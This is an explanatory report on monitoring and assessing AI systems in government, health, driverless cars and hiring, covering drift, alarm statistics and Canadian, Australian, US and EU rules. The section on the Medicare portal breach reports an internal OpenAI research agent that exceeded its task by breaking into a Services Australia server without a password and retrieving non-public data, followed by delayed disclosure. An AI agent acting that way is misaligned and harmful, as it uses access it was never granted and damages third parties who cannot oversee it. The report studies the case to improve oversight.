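The Digital Transformation Agency names two kinds of change for officials to watch for. Data drift is a change in the input data compared with the data used to train the model. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and what the model predicts.

Suppose the self-employed rise from 12% to 20% of the agency's claimants. That is data drift, and staff can measure it without knowing which claims are fraudulent. Credit-scoring analysts often use the population stability index, which adds up the following for each group:

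(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

The self-employed contribute 0.08 × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.12), or 0.041. Everyone else contributes −0.08 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.88), or 0.008. The total is 0.049, and by a common rule of thumb anything under 0.1 is too small to matter.

The change could matter a good deal to claimants. If the detector wrongly flags 3.2% of honest self-employed claimants and 0.7% of other honest claimants, its overall rate of wrong flags rises from 1% to 1.2%, and their number from 980 a year to nearly 1,180, although it treats each claimant exactly as before. The agency would do better to watch the groups on which its own tests found the detector more error-prone than to rely on a general index.

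Concept drift is harder to detect. Suppose the agency stops counting the wages of claimants' adult children as household income. The payslips look the same as last year's, so the index stays near zero, but an income gap caused by a daughter's wages no longer suggests fraud. Officials know about a rule change in advance and can retest the detector before the new rule takes effect. They get no such warning when fraudsters stop hiding income and start inventing tenants. The agency can discover that change only from the outcomes of investigations, which take time.

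### Late and missing outcomes

Suppose investigations of flagged claims take between two weeks and six months. The simple cases finish first, so early results for June's flags don't represent the whole month. A manager who compares June's finished cases with all of January's could see an improvement that does not exist. It is fairer to compare every month's flags at the same age, such as 12 weeks, and to show how many cases are still open. This delays the figures by about three months.

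The agency never learns whether some flagged claims were honest. An honest claimant may be too ill, busy or frightened to answer the investigator's letter, and staff may then close the claim as fraudulent. At the higher threshold, 98 of every 238 flags fall on honest claims. If half of those claimants give up, the records show only 49 wrong flags, or 21%, when the true share is 41%. A process that discourages more honest claimants therefore makes the detector look more accurate. The agency can avoid this by recording "no response" as a separate outcome and following up a sample of those cases by phone.

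While staff wait for outcomes, they can watch signals that need no investigation, such as the number of claims flagged each week. The detector normally flags about 46. If it began wrongly flagging 2% of honest claims instead of 1%, the number would rise to about 65. The monitoring plan sets a limit of 66, which is three standard deviations (a measure of chance variation) above the usual count. After such a rise, the alarm would take a little over two weeks on average to sound. Staff could not tell from the alarm whether the extra flags were mistakes or real fraud, but they would have a reason to check well before the first investigations ended.

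### Choosing cases for human review

Reviewers who checked only flagged claims would never find the fraud that the detector misses. At the higher threshold, 9,762 of every 10,000 claims go unflagged, and 60 of those are fraudulent. A random sample of 500 unflagged claims would contain about three fraudulent ones.

Staff can find more fraud by looking where it is more likely. Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged claims scored just below the threshold and contain 40 of the 60 frauds. If staff review 250 claims from that group and 250 from the rest, they will find about ten or eleven frauds, compared with three in the random sample. To estimate the total, they have to count each fraud near the threshold as four and each fraud from the rest as about 35. Because a single find in the second group adds about 35 to the estimate, the total is only slightly more precise than the one from the random sample.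 Targeted review helps staff learn what kinds of fraud the detector misses, but a random sample is simpler and nearly as good for tracking how much it misses.

### How long an alarm takes

The benefits agency's chatbot is a simpler example for calculating when an alarm would sound, because staff can grade an answer in the same week the chatbot gives it. Suppose 2% of its answers are normally wrong, and a change to the housing documents raises that to 4%. Staff grade 100 random answers a week and sound the alarm when the measured error rate is more than three standard deviations above normal.

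1. The standard deviation of the weekly rate is √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 100), or 1.4 percentage points.
2. The limit is 2% + 3 × 1.4%, or 6.2%. With 100 answers, it takes seven wrong ones to exceed it.
3. When the true rate is 4%, the binomial distribution gives a 10.6% chance of seven or more wrong answers in a week.
4. The average wait is 1 ÷ 0.106, or 9.4 weeks.

With 1,000 answers a week, the standard deviation falls to 0.44 percentage points and the limit to 3.3%, so it takes 34 wrong answers to exceed the limit. If the true error rate is 4%, the chance of reaching 34 in a given week is about 85%, and the average wait until that happens is 1.2 weeks. The table adds two other designs.

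| Answers graded a week | Alarm rule | Wrong answers that trigger it | Average wait after errors double | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Three standard deviations | 7 | 9.4 weeks | 4.7 years |
| 300 | Three standard deviations | 14 | 3.2 weeks | 5.9 years |
| 1,000 | Three standard deviations | 34 | 1.2 weeks | 7.9 years |
| 100 | Two standard deviations | 5 | 2.7 weeks | 20 weeks |

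The chatbot answers 600 enquiries a day, or 3,000 in a five-day week, so the doubling produces 60 extra wrong answers a week. About 560 extra wrong answers would reach claimants before the alarm sounded with 100 reviews a week, and about 70 with 1,000. If grading takes three minutes an answer, 100 reviews take 5 hours of staff time a week and 1,000 take 50. Grading 300 answers takes 15 hours and looks like a reasonable compromise. The two-deviation rule takes even less staff time, provided staff will tolerate two or three false alarms a year and keep taking alarms seriously.

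Some waits would also be much longer than the average. With 100 reviews and the stricter rule, about one time in ten the alarm would take more than 20 weeks to sound.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for a chatbot. If one deadline changes, every answer about it will be wrong, so weekly results will vary more than the formula predicts. Graders also have to stay equally strict from week to week.

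If staff recalculate the "normal" error rate every quarter, a slow rise from 2% to 4% over a year could fail to trigger the alarm. The agency should keep comparing errors with the rate it accepted in the assessment. It can also use a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small excesses from week to week and usually detects a lasting rise sooner than checking each week separately.

### What the Canadian, Australian and American rules require

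| Tool | Monitoring duty | Frequency | What triggers a reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Processes to monitor outcomes for unintended results and check compliance with the law | On a schedule that the department sets | The scheduled date, or a change in functionality or scope |
| Australia | Regular monitoring of whether the system works as intended and whether staff are managing its risks | The agency proposes intervals; a high-risk use needs a review at least every 12 months | A material change in scope, usage or operation |
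| United States, M-25-21 | Testing and periodic human review, where feasible | On a schedule that the agency sets | The scheduled date, or a significant modification |

None of the three sets an error limit or a sample size. A department could satisfy their wording with a monitoring process too small to detect errors doubling within a year.

Canada links assessment and monitoring most directly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests aligning the assessment's review schedule with outcome monitoring, and recommends more frequent reviews when a system handles high volumes, affects many clients, operates in a fast-changing environment or is rated Level III or IV. The 2023 version of the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)* (2019) also requires departments to publish information on how effective and efficient each system is. This could let outsiders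 see results regularly, though a department can probably meet the requirement with figures on processing time.

Australia's question 6.6 has the clearest connection to testing. Officials describe how and how often they will monitor their acceptance criteria, and the Digital Transformation Agency tells them to re-examine the monitoring plan after events such as upgrades, error reports or changes in the input data. The policy behind the form imposes firmer duties. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires agencies to check and update an assessment after a material change, and to report the yearly review of a high-risk use to a board or senior executive. Agencies have until 30 April 2027 to decide whether the policy covers systems already running and to apply it to those it covers. A yearly review is a sensible backstop, but the chatbot could give more than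 3,000 extra wrong answers between reviews.

The American memorandum, issued by the Office of Management and Budget, is the most specific about what monitoring must be able to detect: unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system after deployment, and changes to its context or data. An agency that tracked only its chatbot's error rate would not meet this requirement, because it must also detect changes in the model or the claimants.

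### Articles 26, 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act

EU law divides monitoring between the deployer and the developer. Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk system must monitor it according to the developer's instructions and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the developer and the regulator and suspend use. It must also report any serious incident immediately, starting with the developer.

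Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to run a post-market monitoring system that collects and analyses performance data throughout the product's life. Deployers may supply this data, and for the fraud detector they would have to supply most of it, because only the agencies know which flags turned out to be wrong. A developer with many customers could spot problems that each customer would miss alone. If ten agencies each grade 100 answers a week from the same chatbot, together they grade 1,000, enough to notice a doubling of errors in little more than a week. Contracts should specify what outcome data the agency will send and what warnings it will receive.

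Articles 72 and 73 began to apply on 2 August 2026. Unlike Article 26, they are outside the part of the Act that the EU postponed in the 2026 amendment, and the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke gives them no later date. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027 for listed uses or August 2028 for regulated products. Article 86, on explanations, is in the same position.

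Reading the dates literally, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* treats both articles as applicable since August 2026 to the developers of certain regulated products. But the duties probably have little practical effect until the matching definition applies, since a developer cannot check continuing compliance with requirements that do not yet bind it. A cautious product developer would start monitoring anyway. For the benefits agency's supplier, the date to plan for is December 2027, unless the longer transition for systems already on the market applies.

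The monitoring template has changed too. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026, with a list of what each plan must include. The amendment replaces that with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* calls the planned template voluntary and lists it among its work for 2026. Developers of listed systems must still have a monitoring plan, and if the Commission publishes the template on the last permitted day, they will have three months between the template and their deadline.

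Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents to the national regulator. The reporting period starts when the developer or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

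The developer may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. For the fraud detector, this favours switching it off over patching it overnight, since a patch could destroy evidence of what went wrong.

Many of the failures in the monitoring plan would not count as serious incidents. A wrongly stopped payment might qualify if unlawful discrimination caused it, but a doubling of wrong flags across all groups might not. The agency's own incident log therefore needs a lower threshold than the one in the law. The Act called for official guidance on reporting serious incidents by 2 August 2025, but the Commission still listed it as planned for 2026.

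### When a supplier changes the model without notice

Suppose the company retrains the detector without telling anyone. The screen looks the same and the purpose is unchanged, but the detector now flags 65 claims a week instead of 46. Whether the agency has to reassess depends on which definition applies.

- In Canada, neither the functionality nor the scope has obviously changed, so the department might wait for the next scheduled review.
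- In Australia, the update is arguably a material change in the system's operation. The policy also advises agencies to monitor changes that vendors make and suggests using contracts to get information about updates.
- In the United States, a significant modification is one that meaningfully alters the system's impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. The retrained detector fits, because the old error rates no longer describe it.
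- In the EU, a "substantial modification" is a change that the developer did not plan in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A developer that planned for regular retraining may be able to stay outside the definition.

The American test is the most useful of these for an agency to adopt, because it depends on whether the old evidence is still valid. Under the EU test, however, a planned update can make the deployer's own test results out of date without counting as a substantial modification.

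All four definitions depend on someone knowing about the change. The agency can check for changes itself by sending the detector the same 200 old claims every week. If the detector normally gives identical claims identical scores, any difference means that the model, its settings or the data feed has changed. An update that alters only one score in 50 would leave all 200 scores unchanged less than 2% of the time (0.98²⁰⁰). For a chatbot, staff would have to ask each fixed question several times and compare the share of acceptable answers.

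When the scores change, the agency could proceed as follows:

1. Hold new flags, or return to the previous version if the company still offers it.
2. Ask the company what changed and when.
3. Run the acceptance tests again on claims that the company has never seen.
4. Recheck every claim flagged since the last clean weekly run, which in this example means about 65.
5. Correct the assessment and send it back to the approving officer.

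The same steps are appropriate after other events that undermine the earlier evidence, such as a new benefit rule, a new group of claimants or a drift alarm that staff cannot explain. A minor fix should not need the whole procedure. If the 200 scores are unchanged and the company's notes describe a change to the login page, a dated entry in the review log is enough.

### The Medicare portal breach

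A deployer can do all of this and still be harmed by an AI system it does not use. In June 2026, an agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

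| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that takes security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
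| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicine. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It first failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported no evidence of access to personal information, although investigations were continuing. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation unacceptable, criticised the delay and the use of a general mailbox, and ordered an urgent review.

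Services Australia could not have caught the breach through an impact assessment of its own AI, because it had not deployed the agent and had no use case to assess. The breach also appears to fall outside the government's definition of an AI incident. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* limits the term to AI used by an Australian Government agency or under its direction, though agencies may add other circumstances. Ordinary security work had a better chance of preventing the breach, because the agent exploited a weakness that a human intruder could also have used.

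OpenAI was in a better position to assess the risk, but a form that focused on the agent's purpose might have missed it, because research into public health spending sounds harmless. The danger came from what the agent could do during the task, with internet access and few safeguards. An assessment of an agent should therefore rate the systems it can reach as well as its task, and count the owners of those systems among the affected people.

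A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If a 15-day limit like the one in Article 73 had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did. But Article 73 itself probably would not have covered an internal research agent, and a deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would not have shortened the first 54 days. Only closer monitoring of the agent by OpenAI, or of the portal by Services Australia, could have shortened that period.

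There are still few rules for reporting such events. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that earlier in September, after a separate incident involving its agents and a German wiki, OpenAI acknowledged that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour in training, testing or use. The company was drafting a voluntary framework. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not cover these events and that expanding the laws would be more durable than voluntary disclosure. His case for expanding the laws seems right for harm to outsiders, who have no contract with the developer and no other way to make it inform them.

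The benefits agency can still prepare for other people's agents. It can add them to the hazard list for its claims portal, set an alarm for unusual requests, and have someone read the security inbox every day, including weekends. Services Australia's staff took almost 36 hours to see OpenAI's email and began checking the vulnerability only after the weekend.

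## How health, transport and employment assessments differ

The benefits agency can check whether a fraud flag was right by investigating the claim, but in other sectors errors can be easier or harder to find. If a radiologist misses a breast tumour, the patient is often diagnosed before her next screening, and doctors can then recheck her last mammogram. Police usually write a report after a serious car crash. An employer that rejects an applicant almost never learns how well that person would have done the job. Regulators' powers also vary, from refusing a company a permit to reading a summary two years later.

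### An assessment in exchange for NHS scans

An early design for health care used access to data to get developers to do impact assessments. England's NHS AI Lab planned a National Medical Imaging Platform, a large collection of scans on which companies and researchers could train and test models. *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies data and AI, proposed a process for deciding who could use the platform. Under the institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022), a team had to complete an assessment before the lab would grant access.

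The process had seven steps:

1. The team writes down what its system is for, who could benefit and who could come to harm.
2. A data access committee filters the applications.
3. The team discusses the project with a panel of patients and members of the public.
4. It revises the assessment in light of what they said.
5. The committee decides whether to grant access.
6. The lab publishes the assessment.
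7. The team updates it as the project changes.

Two of these steps are stronger than anything in the Canadian or Australian forms. Patients could comment before the model existed, when its design was still easy to change, and a committee outside the team could refuse access to the scans. But a team that has not yet trained a model has no error rates to show, so the committee could judge whether a plan was sensible but not whether the resulting system would be reliable. The committee would also lose most of its influence once the team had the scans, so a hospital that later bought the product would still need its own assessment.

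The NHS Transformation Directorate's *Governing the use of data for AI* describes a trial of the assessment process for national imaging collections such as the National Covid-19 Chest Imaging Database. The design is a useful model for other owners of valuable data, but the NHS does not appear to have published the trial's results, so there is little evidence that the process changed what developers built.

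### A randomised trial in breast screening

Few other uses of AI have evidence as strong as that for breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two screening procedures. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

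| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), according to epocrates. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier results from the same trial showed a 44% cut in the work of reading scans.

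The trial's great advantage over a test of the software alone is that it tested the whole procedure, including the radiologists. If wrong suggestions from the software misled some of them, as in the earlier mammogram experiment, the results include that harm.

The trial leaves several questions open, and some arithmetic shows why the main figure needs care. Each group had about 53,000 women.

1. The interval cancer rates amount to about 82 cases with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11.
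2. If the interval cancers are the ones that screening missed, the published sensitivities imply about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76.
3. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards.

Some of the other 65 were probably cancers that the next screening would have caught, so these women were diagnosed earlier. Others may have been so slow-growing that they would never have caused harm, and treating them was unnecessary. The trial's results cannot yet distinguish the two groups. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to 78.4%, which is most of the rise to 80.5%.

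The fall of about 12% in interval cancers was not statistically significant. Because the counts were small, the rough 95% range is wide, from 35% fewer to 18% more. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) correctly calls this a non-inferiority result, meaning the trial ruled out AI being worse by more than a preset margin. The trial did not show that AI prevents deaths. Showing that would take many more years and probably more women.

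The mammography study also tested only one product in one country. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara 1.7.0. The study provides good evidence about that version, but a hospital that buys a later one also needs to know how the developer checked that the changes did not make the software worse.

### Approving updates in advance

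The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses that problem with predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer usually has to make a new submission before it significantly modifies a medical device. That could mean months of delay for a model that its developer wants to retrain twice a year. In the plan, the manufacturer describes future changes as part of its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

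The current version of the guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists three parts of a plan. For an invented mammography product, they might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Retrain the model to read images from two new types of scanner |
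| Method for developing, testing and introducing them | Use at least 5,000 new images; test on images that the developers have never seen; release only if sensitivity and specificity stay within set limits; keep the old version ready |
| Impact assessment | Accuracy may fall for women with dense breasts, so test them separately |

The FDA's "impact assessment" is much narrower than the documents governments call by that name. It covers the benefits and risks of the planned changes and how the manufacturer will control those risks. A change outside the plan, such as reading scans of a different organ, still needs the normal process.

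The manufacturer should compare every update with the version that the FDA originally reviewed. If the limit instead allowed each update to be up to one percentage point less sensitive than the version before it, sensitivity could fall from 80% to 70% after ten updates without breaking the rule. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that an unacceptable update passes by luck. If each such update has a 5% chance of passing, a manufacturer that tries ten has about a 40% chance that at least one passes.

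These plans seem better than either reviewing every update or trusting the developer. They work best when a stored set of test cases can show whether an update did harm. A benefits agency could write a similar plan into its contract, listing the updates the company may make and the tests each must pass. Any other update would need the agency's approval first.

### Waymo's average and its freeway failures

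Driverless cars also have good outcome data, though one company still lost permission to use California's freeways. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its crash record and compares it with police records for human drivers in the same areas. Through June 2026, Waymo counted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is 82% fewer than its human benchmark of 3.77 per million miles.

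A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a separate research group funded by US insurers, supports the general picture. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The rate of the latter was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

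On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame on 5 November. In a separate incident, another car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was injured and no cars collided. It then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

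Waymo cars had already driven into closed work zones in the spring, and Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco area. Waymo recalled about 4,000 cars and suspended freeway rides, then gradually resumed the rides from late July. The DMV told KQED that the November incidents happened despite the restrictions and fixes that followed the May incidents (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026).

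The crash record and the DMV's order do not contradict each other. Waymo's 82% covers surface streets only, because its cars have not yet driven enough freeway miles for a comparison. An incident without an injury would not count in that figure anyway. Even if neither of these things were true, a rare failure could hardly move the average. Suppose, with invented figures for the work zones, that the cars drive 100 million miles:

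1. At the published rates, they have 67 injury crashes, while human drivers would have 377.
2. The cars meet an active closure once every 100,000 miles, or 1,000 times.
3. They drive into half of the closures, and one entry in 20 injures somebody. That adds 25 injury crashes.
4. The total is 92, which is still 76% below the human figure.

A self-driving car that drove into half the work zones it encountered would be unfit for freeways, yet its average failure rate per mile would still look excellent. An assessment would reveal the problem only if it measured failures per work zone instead.

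Waymo reports that its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The average also combines many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. Waymo replies on its website that recent driving makes up a growing share of the miles, and that splitting the data by version would leave too little to analyse. Both points are fair, so the record is strong evidence about the service as a whole but weaker evidence about the current software.

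### What a safety case adds

Under rules California adopted in April 2026, a company must drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can offer rides, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Those miles can reveal obvious faults but provide little evidence about injuries. By Waymo's human benchmark, an average driver would have about 0.4 injury crashes in 100,000 miles. A car only as safe as that driver would have about a 69% chance of finishing the test without an injury crash. If closures were as rare as in the example, more than a third of companies would finish without encountering one.

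The rules therefore also require a safety case, which makes the company look for dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to happen. Waymo's researchers describe how they approve each release in Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. They use twelve criteria, some about averages and some about particular events. These include:

- predicted crash rates, compared with those of human drivers
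- performance in staged conflicts that other road users cause
- compliance with road rules, including success rates per encounter
- performance in foreseeable situations that could cause severe injuries, and how often the company keeps discovering new ones
- improper stops and cars that someone has to recover

A success rate per encounter is the right measure for work zones. In the example, the cars would succeed in half of their encounters, which is clearly a poor result. Favarò and colleagues argue that companies need both averages and evidence about single events, and the freeway incidents support this argument.

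Waymo had a safety case, but it did not prevent those incidents. Waymo (2025) also reported that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance. Such an audit can show that a company has a sound method and follows it, but cannot guarantee that the company chose the right limit for work zones. Favarò and colleagues deliberately left numerical targets out of their paper, so outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo's limit was too lax or its tests were unlike real closures.

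The DMV will lift its order once Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. By the rule of three, Waymo's cars would have to handle about 300 closures without an error to show that they enter fewer than 1% of closures. At one closure per 100,000 miles, encountering that many by chance would take 30 million miles of driving. Waymo would do better to stage closures on a test track and send cars with safety drivers to real ones.

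On balance, the DMV's order seems reasonable, though it may put more people at risk than it protects. If Waymo's cars are as safe on freeways as they are on city streets, some passengers will now travel with more dangerous human drivers, but nobody has enough freeway data to know. The people most at risk are construction workers, who did not choose to take part, and Waymo's earlier fix had failed. The DMV restricted freeway driving, where the problems had occurred, and let the city service continue because it had a good record.

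California is stricter than the FDA about some changes made after approval. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that a company must get its permit modified for any of seven changes, from the level of automation to the days the cars operate. A modification adds requirements for mileage, documents and the safety case. This may be slow, but a developer can test a retrained image model on a stored set of old cases, which may contain nothing like a new operating condition.

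California will also collect better data, because its new rules require companies to report miles, system failures and stranded cars. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless miles, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for any of Waymo's competitors.

### What Colorado and California require of private companies

US state rules on hiring, lending and insurance rely much less on results. Colorado's 2024 AI law, the first broad one passed by a state, would have required companies using high-risk AI to carry out impact assessments, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*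 (2026).

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty to conduct impact assessments. The law also removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), though general discrimination law still applies. Goodwin attributes the change to worries about overregulation, which also led the Trump administration to try to override state AI laws and the EU to postpone parts of its own.

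Colorado's rewritten AI law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. These include decisions about employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services (Data Privacy + Security Insider, *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect*, 2026). Deployers must give notice before using the tool, keep records for three years, explain decisions in plain language, and let people correct their data and get a meaningful human review (Particle, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law*).

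These rights could help someone whom a lender refused because of a wrong address, but they are much less useful against a pattern of unequal treatment. If a tool rejects women twice as often as men, a rejected applicant can't see that from the explanation of her own decision. Only someone with the results for all applicants can discover it, and the new law no longer requires the company to look for it through an impact assessment. Colorado has dropped the part of the old law most likely to find such problems before they hurt anyone. Companies might have treated the assessments as paperwork, but the state could have fixed that by specifying which tests they must include.

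California went the other way and now requires written risk assessments under its privacy law. Thompson Coburn (2026) lists the activities that trigger one, including selling personal information, processing sensitive information, and training or using automated technology for significant decisions. A business must complete the assessment before it starts, and must involve employees who take part in the processing. The timetable is long:

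| Date | What businesses must do |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Start assessing new activities before they begin |
| 1 January 2027 | Follow the separate rules on automated decisions |
| 31 December 2027 | Finish assessing activities that were already running before 2026 |
| 1 April 2028 | Send the regulator a summary and an attestation that the assessments are complete |

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) gives the deadlines for the summaries and the automated decision rules. Under these deadlines, a lender could hold an assessment for more than two years before the regulator receives even a summary. Because the duty to assess starts from risks to privacy, a careful assessment could cover in detail how a lender stores bank records but include little about how often its model wrongly refuses a loan.

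From 2027, people in California will also have rights to information about automated decisions and, in some cases, to opt out of them. Baker McKenzie's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations Finalized* quotes a definition that covers technology used to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Colorado's standard, "materially influence", is broader. An employer whose manager seriously reviews each application with the help of a score might fall outside California's rules on automated decisions but not outside Colorado's. The California definition gives employers a reason to involve people in decisions, but an employer whose managers only confirm scores may wrongly believe that the rules do not apply.

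### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required evidence about hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check them for bias, publish the results and notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. Suppose a tool recommends 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women:

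1. The selection rates are 20% for men and 15% for women.
2. The impact ratio for women is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75.

Federal officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with it, though the employer might then face a discrimination claim.

The ratio also does not show whether the tool identifies good workers. A tool that chose people at random would score close to 1. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a journalist who tested an AI interview app by answering every question in German and scored six out of nine for English. An audit of selection rates would not have found this fault, because the app could have been equally wrong about everyone. The law also does not cover disability or age, even though accents, pauses and gaps in employment could easily affect a score.

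For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found only 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use the tools it covers, and employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether a tool is covered. An applicant who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law, and the paper's title refers to this uncertainty.

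The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department handled complaints inconsistently and did little enforcement on its own initiative. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

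### Which sectors demand results

| Rules or process | What a company must supply | Evidence of real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| NHS imaging design | An assessment that patients have discussed and a committee has accepted | None, because the model does not exist yet |
| FDA device review | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, which varies with the device | Sometimes a clinical trial; often tests on stored cases |
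| California driverless cars | Test miles, a safety case and a permit | Crashes, miles and system failures, for as long as the cars operate |
| California privacy rules | A risk assessment | Not a central requirement |
| Colorado's new law | Notices, records and explanations | Not a central requirement |
| New York City hiring law | A published bias audit | Selection rates, but not whether the tool chose well |

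California's driverless car rules come closest to requiring evidence of real-world performance. Companies have to keep reporting what happens on the road, and the DMV can restrict one part of a service when the reports show problems. The best evidence in health care is stronger, but no general rule requires it. Most AI devices enter the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. This seldom requires a randomised trial, so a hospital can't assume that a cleared product has evidence like that from Sweden.

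The employment rules mostly accept documents as evidence, partly because nobody records when a qualified applicant is wrongly denied an interview. Police and hospitals, by contrast, record crashes and cancers independently of the software companies. Lenders and insurers fall between these cases. A lender knows which borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have.

Employers could still collect better evidence at modest cost. Suppose a tool recommends 200 of 1,000 applicants. The employer could interview 50 of those and 50 drawn at random from the 800 the tool rejected, without telling the interviewers which were which. If the interviewers judged 60% of the recommended group suitable and 20% of the rejected group, the tool would probably be helping to identify suitable applicants. If the figures were 42% and 38%, using it would be hard to justify. A state could require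 employers to publish that comparison alongside the impact ratio without deciding what score is good enough.

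## Who checks the answers, and how the checks have worked

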